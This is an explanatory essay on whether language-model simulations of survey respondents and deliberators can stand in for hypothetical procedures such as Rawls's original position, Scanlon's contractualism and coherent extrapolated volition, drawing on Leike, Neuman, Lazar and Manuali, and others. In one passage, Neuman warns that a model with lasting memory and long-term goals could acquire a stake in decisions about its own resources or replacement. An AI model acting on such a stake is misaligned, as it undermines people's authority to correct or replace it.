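# Language-model simulations of survey respondents and deliberators as stand-ins for hypothetical procedures

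## What is simulated, and what the simulation stands in for

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the likely next fragment. Its training text comes from many people, so the same model can write as a retired miner in one reply and as a law student in the next. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used this ability to generate survey answers from fictional people, and more recently whole debates between them.

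Philosophers have long argued from imaginary choices. Several of them, and some writers on what an advanced AI should aim at, hold that the right principles are those people would settle on under better conditions than their own, such as not knowing their place in society, having discussed the question fully, or knowing more of the facts. Such a procedure is hypothetical in that its result matters because of what people would choose in it, whether or not anyone ever carries it out. Usually nobody can, so the proposal is to carry it out with simulated participants, which are language models that answer or argue as a particular person or kind of person.

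### How a model comes to answer as a person

In the basic method, a researcher writes a description of a person, puts a question after it, and records what the model writes next. The description, or persona, may be a single line (a woman in her thirties who lives in the United States) or a life story of several paragraphs. Survey researchers call the repeated use of this method silicon sampling. As *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes it, the researcher gives the model a combination of demographic attributes, has it fill in a whole questionnaire as such a person would, and repeats this for many personas until the answers make up a synthetic population.

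Their own prompts have four parts: an instruction, the persona, up to three questions that this imaginary respondent has already answered, and the new question with its options. The earlier answers are included to tie the respondent's answers together. Most previous studies put each question to the model in a fresh prompt, so among respondents who share the same attributes, an answer about religion and an answer about taxes are paired at random.

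Studies also differ in smaller design decisions. Kumagae and Kaneko shuffle the questions and the attributes. They also shuffle answer options that have no natural order, because models tend to favour particular answer labels. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, dropped the labels and offered two positions as plain statements, in random order, with no neutral option. They used 640 Korean personas, four for every combination of sex, age band, education and region, each with a short life story.

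*Justice After Identity* (Neuman 2026) describes persona prompting as producing a probability distribution over responses, conditioned on an identity description and the model's training. A researcher can read these probabilities directly if the software exposes them, or sample answers and count them. If the model gives persona *i* the probability P(A | persona *i*, question) of choosing option A, then the simulated share choosing A in a population of N personas is the average of these N probabilities, which counting sampled answers estimates.

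A setting called temperature controls how random the model's answers are. At temperature 1 the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always gives the most likely answer. If the model puts 55% on option A for some persona, a hundred draws will give about fifty-five As at temperature 1 and all As at temperature 0. Jang and colleagues ran their survey at temperature 0, so any variation in the answers had to come from differences among the personas or from the order in which the two positions appeared.

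Researchers also use this technique to simulate debates. Jang and colleagues simulate a debate among six personas, three on each side of a policy question. In each of three rounds, every agent reads the full transcript and adds one turn to it. The agents also vote privately before the debate and after each round. These votes never enter the transcript, and the researchers use them to see who has changed sides.

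None of this gives the model the life that the persona describes. Neuman points out that a model speaking as a poor woman does not become poor or face eviction. He says it might still use such a person's vocabulary, match the average attitudes of her group, or reconstruct how people in her position weigh one interest against another and disagree among themselves. He thinks only the last would justify treating personas as serious simulations of moral reasoning. That standard is demanding, and the usual comparison with survey results tests little beyond group averages.

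### Reading a gap in percentage points

Those comparisons are given in percentage points. In an invented example, a survey asks 1,000 residents whether their city should charge cars to enter the centre, and 600 say yes. The marginal distribution, meaning the share of respondents who give each answer to this one question, is 60% yes and 40% no. A researcher then puts the question to a model under 1,000 personas that match the residents, and 900 of them say yes. The gap is 90 minus 60, or 30 percentage points, even though the model gave 50% more yes answers than the residents did.

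When there are several questions, researchers usually average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction. If the model's figure is 30 points above the residents' on the first question and 10 points below on the second (20% against 30%), the mean absolute gap is 20 points. Averaging the signed gaps, +30 and −10, would give +10, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel.

A gap of zero between the simulated and actual overall figures can hide large errors within groups. Suppose that half the residents own a car, and that 40% of the owners and 80% of the others favour the charge, so overall support is 60%. A model that puts both groups at 60% matches the overall figure but misses each group's by 20 points. One finer check is individual accuracy, the rate at which simulated answers agree with those of the particular people whose attributes the researcher copied. Kumagae and Kaneko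 go further and compare each respondent's full set of answers, because a synthetic population can match the answer shares on every question and still consist of respondents whose combinations of answers no human gave.

### The hypothetical procedures

The best known of these procedures is the original position. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles free and rational people would choose to govern their society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". Rawls's parties do not know their class, their talents, their idea of a good life, their attitude to risk, the generation they belong to or how rich their society is. They do know economics, psychology and other general facts. Each wants to do well and takes no interest in how the others fare. Since they don't know their own aims, they each prefer more of what Rawls calls primary social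 goods, such as liberties, opportunities and the means to pursue whatever aims they turn out to have. Without the veil, a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to call welfare taxes unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Rawls argues that the parties would choose equal basic rights and duties, and would allow inequalities of wealth and authority only where these benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular.

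Rawls calls the original position "purely hypothetical" and asks why anyone should care about an agreement that nobody made. He replies that people already accept the conditions of the choice, or would after reflection, as fair limits on arguments about justice. If the chosen principles clash with firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, he allows revising either the convictions or the description of the original position, going back and forth until the principles and convictions fit.

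Rawls also writes that anyone can at any time "simulate the deliberations" of the parties, by which he means reasoning under the right restrictions. Because the veil of ignorance hides the parties' differences from them, the same arguments convince them all, and one party picked at random can speak for the rest. They have no basis for bargaining, and Rawls denies that the original position is a gathering of all actual or possible persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, however, Rawls differs from Hume, Smith and Kant in conceiving the moral point of view socially, as a general agreement among representatives of a society's members. Whether the original position is read as one person's reasoning or as a general agreement, silicon sampling fits it awkwardly, because a persona consists largely of the facts that the veil hides. The result also depends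 on how the choice is described. As Neuman notes, the economist John Harsanyi supposed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility, and he arrived at utilitarianism (the doctrine that the best arrangement is the one with the most welfare) rather than Rawls's priority for the worst off. A prompt that only tells a model to choose behind a veil of ignorance does not specify which of these choices it faces.

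The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon dropped the veil of ignorance. In his 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, he proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any system of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". "Informed" excludes agreement based on superstition or false beliefs about consequences, even beliefs a person had good reason to hold. "Unforced" excludes coercion and the pressure of a weak bargaining position. A person's rejection of a principle that burdens them is unreasonable if every alternative would burden others much more.

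Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, rather than whether everyone could reasonably accept it, because the same person could sometimes reasonably do either. Suppose a principle imposes severe and avoidable hardship on a few unusually self-sacrificing people who are willing to bear it. They could reasonably accept the principle, but they could also reasonably reject it, and for Scanlon that is enough to put it in doubt. A poll showing that everyone accepts a principle therefore would not show that it passes his test. Counting supporters and objectors would not show this either, because Scanlon compares the reasons of individuals one by one, and many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains.

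Ideal deliberation differs from both because the discussion itself justifies the result. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held, roughly, that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion that is open to all of them, free of coercion and decided only by the better argument. The American political scientist James Fishkin has worked for decades on putting the same ideal into practice, with participants who get balanced information, hear the competing arguments and judge them on their merits. Participants know who they are, bring their own experience, and can learn things from one another that a solitary reasoner would miss.

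The last procedure comes from writing about AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". In his opening example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, since Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose under all of the conditions above, on questions far harder than this one.

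An extrapolation for a whole species has to include social life because people shape one another, so Yudkowsky rejects working out what each person would become "alone in a padded cell". A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might also counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so he does not mean a majority vote. He wants the AI to track how uncertain an extrapolation is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the people whose wishes it extends. If the uncertainty and contradiction grow too great, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. He imagines that the AI might have a complete readout of Fred's brain, or at least an approximate model of his mind, which is much more information than a paragraph about his age and occupation. He also warns people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily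 agree.

### Real events that go part of the way

Original positions do not occur, but something like ideal deliberation does, in a reduced form. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen at random, who study a question, discuss it and reach a view. (The term normally refers to living people, but Jang and colleagues also apply it to their 640 personas.) Fishkin's deliberative poll is a version designed to measure how opinion changes. Organizers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, bring them together to discuss it in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again and compare the results.

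South Korea held a deliberative poll in 2017 on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its organizers drew the panel from respondents to a first survey and questioned the panelists again at later stages. They also released the first survey's records, so Jang and colleagues could build simulated participants from real respondents and compare them with the panel at each stage.

These events fall well short of the ideal. A poll lasts days at most, participants arrive with unequal confidence and leave with much unread, and somebody has to decide what counts as balanced material. Their high cost also limits how often anyone can hold one, and is a large part of the appeal of simulating them.

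### Three targets

A simulation can aim at any of three things, and the evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

A simulation can aim to reproduce *what people say now*, which for the congestion charge is the 60% in the survey. This is easy to check because many surveys exist and a researcher only has to compare the shares, though the model's training text may have included the published results.

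A simulation can aim at *what people would say after a real discussion*. The same residents might come out at 45%, or at 70%, after a weekend of briefings and argument. A fair check needs a real deliberation on the same question, with opinions recorded before and after, and there are far fewer of those. The simulation also has more to get right, because it must reproduce both the starting opinions and how they change.

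A simulation can also aim at *what idealized people would say*, such as the residents behind a veil of ignorance, or the residents as they would be if they knew more and had thought longer. No survey of such people exists to check the simulation against. The idealized groups also differ from one another. Rawls's parties lack knowledge that real people have, Yudkowsky's people have more of it, and Scanlon's know their own circumstances but all want to find principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Even if a model predicted the congestion-charge survey to the percentage point, that would not show which of these groups it would represent well, if any.

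Jang and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways of judging a simulated discussion. It can be judged by whether it resembles how people actually deliberate, or by whether it comes close to a balanced and inclusive exchange of reasons. A simulated debate might do well on the second measure because, unlike in a real debate, nobody is tired, rude or silent. This difference is a fault if the aim is to learn what a particular public would decide.

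Proposals often move from one target to another. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, for example, suggests having language models imitate the deliberations of mini-publics as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition. Supporters hold that if a model's answers, their variation and its shifts in opinion are enough like those of real people, it can supply useful evidence about procedures that could otherwise be run rarely or never. Opponents reply that present models do not resemble people in the ways that matter, that success in simulating real people would not carry over to idealized ones, and that a simulated citizen has no standing to agree to anything on a real citizen's behalf.

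## The case for letting simulated people stand in for a procedure

Leike (2023) set out the fullest version of the supporters' case in *A proposal for importing society's values*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He worked at OpenAI at the time but presented the idea as his own. He argues that a chatbot with millions of users needs to handle some things the same way for all of them, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke or what to say to someone who asks about abortion. He expects AI systems to take part in weightier decisions later, such as which research to pursue or whether a drug is safe enough to approve. Expertise can answer part of such questions, but the rest depends on values, and reasonable people with the same information can still disagree strongly because they care about different things.

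Technology companies were mostly answering these questions alone. OpenAI's employees wrote a content policy, which sets out what the model may say, and trained the model on it. Leike warns that commercial incentives may determine the answers if nobody sets up a better process. He proposes a process for reaching answers without offering his own, and he admits that a first version would not satisfy even him.

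### From recorded deliberation to simulated deliberation

The process has four steps. First, a company hires people to pick out chatbot conversations that raise a question of values, such as ones about politically sensitive subjects or cases that the content policy leaves unclear. They skip mathematics problems and plain factual questions.

Second, the company pays people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and records what they say and decide. Each participant also writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike prefers this to a list of demographic attributes because people who share them often disagree. AI assistants gather the relevant facts, write a neutral briefing and answer questions, and an AI can act as facilitator. He wants AI to do as much of the intellectual work as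 possible so that participants can concentrate on what they value.

Third, engineers fine-tune a language model on the recordings, meaning they continue its training on this narrower material. The model learns to produce what each participant said, given that participant's written background.

Fourth, when a new value question comes up, several copies of the model deliberate on it, each with a different background, and some rule combines their conclusions into one answer. They could talk until they reach a compromise or hold a ranked vote, but a strongly held minority view tends to lose ranked votes. Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of credits and charges the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, so one vote costs 1 credit and three votes cost 9. A minority can then spend heavily on the issue that affects it most. With real voters this can lead to a black market in votes,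 but a designer can prevent simulated voters from trading.

Leike gives cost and speed as the reasons for not asking real people every time. He estimates that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. At $300,000 each, a million would cost $300 billion. He accepts that a democratic body could write the general principles for training a model, but it could not also judge every training example they apply to. He calculated that gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheap model of early 2023, wrote text for about one two-hundredth of the cost of paying the fastest typist the American minimum wage. A dollar would therefore pay for a discussion that would take people tens of hours. He adds that hard questions might need much longer simulations, which could still be expensive.

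He imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that lets the user contest it. Pressing it starts a simulated mini-public on whether the reply was appropriate. The user can read the whole discussion and its result, or join in. If the simulated mini-public disagrees with ChatGPT, the case can go to human reviewers and from there into ChatGPT's training. Users who want privacy can have the result thrown away. Anyone could then inspect and challenge the chatbot's value judgments, and people who complain often or loudly would get no extra influence.

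Leike says that people should always take part in important decisions, through real mini-publics or other democratic institutions. He describes simulated mini-publics as a much cheaper approximation and does not want them to replace real ones. The case for simulation is therefore strongest for small decisions that nobody would otherwise deliberate on, where the alternative is a company's guess.

### How to tell whether the imitation is good

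Leike considers three measures. The first is validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts transcripts held out of its training. He finds it uninformative because it mostly reflects specific word choices, whereas he cares about the values and general spirit of the discussion. The second is to ask the recorded participants how well the model represents them, which at least tracks whether people feel represented. The third is to put the same question to a simulated and a real mini-public and compare their decisions. He ranks this one best because the simulation is supposed to reach the decision that real people would reach. It is also the most expensive because every comparison requires a real mini-public, so it can't cover most of the questions that users would raise with the contest button.

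A group at Google DeepMind has also worked on judging an imitation by its results. Leike mentions earlier DeepMind work, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, as a first step in his direction. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for particular people. They used data from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom who discussed questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a mediating language model drafted a statement meant to win everyone's agreement. Each participant then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

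Jarrett and colleagues train the substitutes to imitate what the participants wrote, but argue that close imitation is the wrong test of a good representative. It is too strict in one way, because a critique can be reworded without changing the revised statement. It is also too lax, because small errors in a participant's first contribution can grow as the process goes on. They propose to compare outcomes instead:

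gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | real participants], E[Q(ω) | substitutes] )

Here τ is the decision procedure, ω is the final outcome, and Q(ω) lists how much each participant gains from that outcome. E is the average over many runs, and L is any measure of the distance between two such lists. The researcher looks for the procedure and the way of scoring gains, among those considered, that make the distance largest. If even this largest distance is small, the substitutes are good.

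Q lists each participant's gain separately, so it can show harm to one person that an average would hide. In an invented example, three residents rate the statement they reach together at 6, 7 and 3 out of 10. When a model replaces the third resident, the group reaches a statement that the three real residents would rate at 7, 8 and 1. The average is the same, but the third resident has lost two points because the model represented them poorly.

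Jarrett and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning models to act as such representatives is feasible. Their test is narrower than Leike's proposal, though, because participants communicate only through the mediator and never see one another's opinions or critiques, so the experiment does not involve people persuading each other. A small gap in results would also leave open whether the substitute reached its result for the person's own reasons. This matters on views like Scanlon's or Habermas's, in which those reasons justify the result.

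### The drawbacks Leike concedes

Leike lists several drawbacks himself. Most people would never take part, and the people recorded in the second step would have far more influence than everyone else. A simulated mini-public also loses part of the appeal of a real one, which is that anyone might be chosen. The process relies on complicated technology that most people do not understand, which he considers a large drawback for legitimacy. When a decision turns out badly, anyone can read the transcript to see what went wrong, but there is no person to hold responsible.

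The aggregation rule may determine much of the outcome, and the combined result may reproduce existing differences in power. Models also pick up harmful stereotypes from their training text, and Leike expects removing them to take a lot of work. He expects the imitation to be worse for rare views and for questions unlike those in the recordings. Even a faithful simulation could give a silly answer, as the British public did when it chose "Boaty McBoatface" in an online poll to name a research ship.

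He also says it is technically hard to simulate people who learn about a new subject and change their minds during a discussion. The models of 2023 could adapt to their prompts, but he did not think this amounted to a person thinking deeply about a difficult subject. Later researchers have tried to add what was missing. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) describes a framework in which, after every remark, even the simulated participants who stay silent update a record of their understanding, concerns and readiness to speak. The discussion can therefore change each participant's state, though not necessarily as it would change a real listener's.

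Leike weighs these drawbacks against some advantages besides cost. The organizers can publish the whole discussion, so people can check whether anyone argued for their view. People can also write their own background and see what a simulated version of themselves would say. A simulated mini-public could consider private or highly technical information that nobody could show to a room of citizens. It could also include people whom no organizer could recruit, such as an Asian transgender man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes Greg Egan's novels and may not exist. However, Leike also says that the simulation can only be kept on course by checking it against real people. This requires the backgrounds of people who could actually deliberate, so the check isn't possible for someone who doesn't exist.

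Near the end he asks whether he would accept this process from behind a veil of ignorance, and says it depends on the alternatives. He worries that the proposal uses technology to solve a problem that technology created, and he thinks people without technical knowledge may reasonably be sceptical. He still finds the process much more transparent than what most technology companies do, which he admits is a low standard.

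### The link to coherent extrapolated volition

Leike describes the proposal as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, though the two differ greatly. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the extrapolated people would know everything the AI knew, and the AI would act on their wishes only to the extent that most of them then wanted the same things. Leike's simulated participants know what a briefing contains and keep the values of the people they imitate.

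He sees the connection in teaching an AI how people think about value questions. To complete it, the simulated people would have to revise their views over time, simulating intellectual and moral progress. His proposal deliberately omits this because it aims to represent the values of people alive now. When real people change their minds, the company records new deliberations and retrains the model, so moral progress can go no faster than it does among humans. In the longer run, he would like to replace each simulated participant with an AI that is much more capable than that person but shares their values, though he notes that people's values tend to change as they learn to think more critically. If each person had such an AI, aligning AI with a whole society would reduce to aligning one AI with one person.

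### Many populations in one model

Leike assumes that a page or two about someone can make a model write roughly as that person would. The best-known argument for this comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They argue that a model contains many distributions of opinion, each tied to particular groups and circumstances, and that the text placed before a question selects among them. Critics had instead described language models as biased in one overall direction. Argyle and colleagues call the property they hope for "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output match those in real groups of people.

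The argument uses ordinary conditional probability. Write *b* for a kind of background, and the share of a population choosing option A is

P(A) = Σ P(A | *b*) × P(*b*), summed over all backgrounds *b*.

A model's training text may come disproportionately from some backgrounds, which would make its P(*b*) wrong. A researcher can replace P(*b*) with shares from a census or a survey, so that the model only has to supply P(A | *b*).

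Take the invented congestion charge again, where 40% of car owners and 80% of other residents were in favour. If nine-tenths of the relevant text came from people without cars, the model's unprompted estimate of support would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. If the researcher prompts it with equal numbers of owners and non-owners, the estimate is 60%, the true figure. This correction works only if the model has learned each group's opinion accurately. If it also puts car owners' support at 80%, the estimate is 80% whatever the proportions.

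Argyle and colleagues set four conditions for simulating survey respondents. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to guess the persona's main attributes from the answers. The answers should also follow naturally from the persona, in tone as well as content. Finally, ideas, demographics and behaviour should be related in the simulated data as they are in human data. The first three concern whether single answers are convincing, and a model could meet them by giving stereotyped answers. The fourth matters most for a simulated population. Argyle and colleagues reported close agreement between GPT-3 and American election surveys, though there is plenty of training text about elections.

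If the argument holds, the organizer of a simulated mini-public can choose its composition freely. The organizer can give ten seats to a group too small to get a seat on a real panel of a hundred, and can rerun the discussion with a different mix to see whether the decision changes, a check that Leike recommends. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) calls models conditioned on survey data, demographic profiles or a person's earlier statements "democratic proxy citizens". The uses it suggests for them include forecasting votes on new proposals and filling gaps in participation.

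### A view from everywhere

Both of these arguments need many personas, but Neuman makes a case for starting with none. He doubts that people can reason from behind Rawls's veil, because a wealthy person who tries still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. There is also a moral objection, since telling people to forget their race may mean telling them to forget what racism has done to them. The supposedly impartial standpoint might then be that of the people whose circumstances already count as normal.

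Rawls sought impartiality by having people set aside their identities. A language model has no class, race or childhood to set aside, and it learned from text that reflects many of them. Neuman suggests that a model may approach impartiality by representing many identities. He calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere". A model can reproduce the arguments of employers and workers, or of colonizers and the colonized, and it has no stake in the policy it recommends.

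Using a single model fits the original position better in one respect than using a group of personas, since one of Rawls's parties can speak for all of them. But each of those parties wants to do well, and a model has no life of its own to protect, so a researcher would still have to tell it to choose on behalf of someone and specify what that person wants.

Neuman offers the thesis as a hypothesis. He suggests four reasons a model might give impartial-sounding answers. It might reason in Rawls's way, ignoring identity and protecting basic liberties and the worst off. It might produce a statistical compromise among the positions in its training text. It might repeat the outlook of the educated, English-speaking institutions that wrote much of that text. Or later training might have rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion. A recommendation to tax the rich could come from any of these, but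 only the first would make the model resemble a party in the original position.

Neuman points out that the training text is far from a fair sample of humanity, so the second explanation is less democratic than it may sound. Affluent and literate people write and preserve more, and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalized groups. He proposes experiments to separate the four explanations. In his abstract he announces a comparison of human and model judgments on moral dilemmas, but the draft contains no such data, so the view from everywhere remains untested.

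He also warns that any impartiality a model has may not last. It depends on the model having nothing at stake, and a model that works inside an organization, with a lasting memory and long-term goals, could acquire a stake in decisions about its own resources or replacement. He would therefore use models as advisers and leave the authority to decide with people and their institutions. Models could compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out judgments that contradict one another, which would help with the back-and-forth between principles and convictions that Rawls recommends.

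### Practice and quick consultation

Some scholars of democratic deliberation make the more modest case that simulations can help prepare for and improve discussions among people. Their clearest example is training facilitators, the people who keep a citizens' discussion fair and on topic. A large mini-public needs many facilitators, and they learn mainly by doing the job. A trainee could watch a simulated discussion, step in at any moment and see how the participants respond. Afterwards the simulated participants could fill in a questionnaire about how fairly the trainee treated them. The trainee could also go back to a moment that went badly and try something else, which is impossible with real citizens.

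Their other main example is consultation in an emergency. Oregon held a citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in July and August 2020, only months after the virus reached the state, but the main controversies were already well under way. A health official could prepare for the next pandemic by working out which groups a simulation should include and which old grievances it should take into account. When a new virus appeared, the official could add its details and have a simulated debate about travel bans or quarantine within minutes. Community groups would receive a short report of the debate and reply within the first three days. A concrete draft gives people something to correct, even if it may seem odd to put a machine's text between officials and the public.

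These scholars also see uses for simulations in towns that cannot afford a citizens' assembly, and in research. An experiment comparing two ways of running a deliberation needs many complete deliberations of each kind, which is rarely affordable with real people. The scholars assume that good simulations are possible, and leave it to later research to show that existing models can produce them. Facilitator training depends least on that assumption, because a trainee can learn from a realistic quarrel even if it represents nobody's actual opinions.

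### A constitution by simulated debate

In 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* invited teams to propose ways for the public to help set policy on how models behave. It encouraged questions that a yes or no could not answer, such as how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes. *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an early response. Every voter would write a constitution for AI, meaning a short set of instructions for a language model. GPT would take two of the constitutions, simulate a debate between their supporters, and merge them into one that both sides would accept. It would repeat this until one constitution remained. With 1,024 voters, what each person wrote would have to be kept through ten rounds of merging to appear in the final text.

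The trial used social groups in place of voters, and the model played every part. It listed several dozen groups, chose five as the most common (millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists), and wrote a constitution of a few sentences for each. Millennials then debated women, conservatives debated liberals, and the two merged groups debated each other. The trial ended there, without a debate involving the environmentalists.

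According to the post, GPT did little more than combine everyone's ideas, and the writer hoped more rounds of debate would change this. The merged texts also lost ideas. The conservatives' constitution called for limited government, personal responsibility and free markets, but all three were gone after the merger with the liberals. The rule of law was lost in the next merger. The women's demand for gender equality was also missing from the final text, which instead promised an inclusive society and action against biases. No group refused anything in any debate, and each objection led within a turn or two to a compromise, usually a vaguer phrase. The model's first list had included supporters and opponents of both abortion and gun rights, who would have been harder to reconcile, but none of them took part.

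One commenter objected that the method relies too much on a black box and on whatever the model had absorbed from the internet about how opinions differ, and wanted users to contribute at every stage. The post's writer agreed that voters could be allowed to replace individual steps of a debate or a merger, and had already submitted a joint grant proposal that added a second method in case simulated debate did not represent people's arguments. The trial shows that the procedure is easy to run, but nobody from the five groups saw or approved the text written in their name, so we learn very little from it about what those groups would accept.

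### What has to be true

Supporters need different facts for different uses. Apart from facilitator training, their arguments depend on some or all of these claims:

- When a prompt describes a person, the model answers as people of that description do, even on questions that its training text did not cover. Argyle and colleagues' argument rests entirely on this, and Leike's needs it to hold after fine-tuning.
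- Simulated people differ from one another about as much as real people do, including people who share a description. Otherwise a hundred simulated citizens add little to one, and no voting rule can protect a minority opinion that never appears.
- Results stay much the same when a researcher changes the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, the settings or the model. If they don't, whoever writes the prompt has more say than any simulated citizen.
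- Simulated participants change their minds in discussion about as often as real ones, in similar directions and in response to similar arguments. A contest button that ran only a survey would not need this, but a simulated mini-public does.
- A small number of real deliberations is enough to detect and correct errors on questions that no real group has discussed. If every question needed its own real mini-public as a check, the savings would vanish.
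- A model's impartial-sounding answers come from combining many standpoints, and do not merely repeat the outlook of those who wrote most of its training text or rated its replies. Only Neuman's thesis needs this.
- Accuracy about people as they are is evidence about people who know more, or who do not know their place in society. Leike's contest button can do without this claim. His step towards coherent extrapolated volition cannot, and no survey or mini-public can test it directly.

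## The case for keeping simulated people out, or in a smaller role

Most of those claims are about accuracy, and experiments can help test them. Some critics would object whatever the experiments showed, because they think part of the value of democratic discussion lies in people doing it themselves. In their view, even a perfect imitation of a citizen would leave something out. Other critics see a use for simulated discussion, as long as nobody mistakes it for a report of what the public thinks.

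### What a perfect imitation would leave out

Lazar and Manuali (2025) make the fullest argument of this kind in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They reviewed projects from the year or so after GPT-4's release in early 2023 that used language models to summarise public comments, draft statements for a group to agree on, lead discussions or represent individual voters, as Jarrett and colleagues' substitutes do.

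They ask how well each use serves six democratic values, three of which they consider good in themselves. An equal say affirms that citizens are equals, even though some hold office over others. It also authorises those who govern and makes them answerable. Political activity lets people exercise civic virtue, which on some views is part of a good life. The other three are benefits of democracy, which gives the losing side a reason to accept defeat, lets people change their views by dealing with opponents, and pools knowledge that no single person has.

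In discussing models that represent voters, Lazar and Manuali assume for the sake of argument that the models are accurate. They admit that politicians often represent voters badly, and that a faithful agent for every voter might bring some of the benefits of direct participation with little effort. But nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an agent. The voters' preferences also stay as the first survey recorded them. Surveying people again at intervals would fix that, but it would not give them the experience of meeting an opponent and coming to understand the other side. A simulated resident who comes to support the congestion charge in a simulated debate does not change the actual resident's mind.

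Lazar and Manuali also doubt that an "ersatz deliberation" among agents would reach equally good decisions, because real opponents uncover information that would otherwise stay hidden, and people active in public life sometimes propose things that nobody yet believes in. They allow that a much more elaborate simulation might recover these benefits, so better models could weaken this part of their case, but not their argument about participation.

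Audrey Tang (2026), formerly Taiwan's digital minister, compares handing work blindly to an AI with sending a robot to the gym. The robot can lift a lot of weight, but the person doesn't gain the muscle or friends they wanted. Two months earlier, Tang (2026) had linked the comparison to a distinction by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. A tool is complementary if people keep or improve the ability it supports once the tool is taken away, and competitive if that ability has declined. By that test, simulated selves might be competitive tools, since citizens who let them do the arguing might get excellent policies but become worse at arguing, listening and giving way.

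Neuman thinks a model may approach impartiality, but he denies that personas can replace participation. He writes that people have political standing as well as opinions, and a government that owes a community a hearing cannot provide one by asking a model what the community would say. He calls this substitution "technocratic ventriloquism". Affected people must be able to correct the model's account of them and dispute how much weight it gives them. More accurate predictions would not remove the duty to hear them, just as a judge who could predict a defendant's testimony word for word would still owe her a hearing.

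### Whether these objections reach an imaginary procedure

All three arguments assume that a simulation displaces something people would otherwise do. A defender can reply that a simulated original position displaces nothing. No citizen has ever exercised civic virtue behind a real veil of ignorance, so the simulation takes that chance from no one. Nor does anyone lose a vote there and need a reason to accept defeat. The original position was never an actual agreement, as Neuman himself points out, so simulating it does not imply that anyone was consulted. The same reply applies to extrapolated volition, since nobody can invite the people we would become if we had grown up further together.

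The reply works well against the argument from standing, because Rawls's parties are not a community with a right to be heard. It works less well against the argument that people benefit from the practice of deliberating. Rawls thinks anyone can reason under the veil of ignorance, and someone who asks a model for the verdict gets no practice at it. The reply is weakest for ideal deliberation, because real discussions that approximate it do take place, and the reply covers only discussions that nobody would have held.

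Critics can answer that somebody would still use the result. A simulated debate governs nobody if it only leads a philosopher to think again, but it affects people whom nobody consulted if a company trains its chatbot on the verdict or a ministry writes it into a regulation. Lazar and Manuali hold that every use of state power should be subject to a decision procedure to which each citizen may contribute equally. That requirement applies to the regulation, whatever hypothetical procedure produced it.

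Rawls's answer to why a hypothetical agreement should matter also gives the critics some support, because it relies on people being able to follow the argument from fair conditions to the principles. A simulation that returns only a verdict gives them no argument to follow. Lazar and Manuali make a similar complaint about models that write consensus statements. Someone who loses a majority vote can see how the votes produced the result, but nobody can inspect how a model arrived at its statement, reliably reproduce the statement, or rule out that someone steered it. Leike would publish the transcripts of his simulated mini-publics, which helps, but the reasons the simulated participants give may not be the reasons the model wrote what it did.

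I think the objection from standing therefore applies to using a simulation to authorise decisions, and leaves open whether we can learn from one. If there were grounds to trust a simulated original position, it could still be evidence about which principles are just, without giving anyone the right to impose them.

The case against simulated people is stronger for some decisions than for others. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation count for much more when a state coerces people than when a company sets conversational norms for a chatbot, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. Leike's contest button is closer to the chatbot case, and he keeps real people in important decisions. But he also expects AI systems to take part in approving drugs, and people who have got used to a procedure for decisions about racist jokes might accept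 it for drug approval too.

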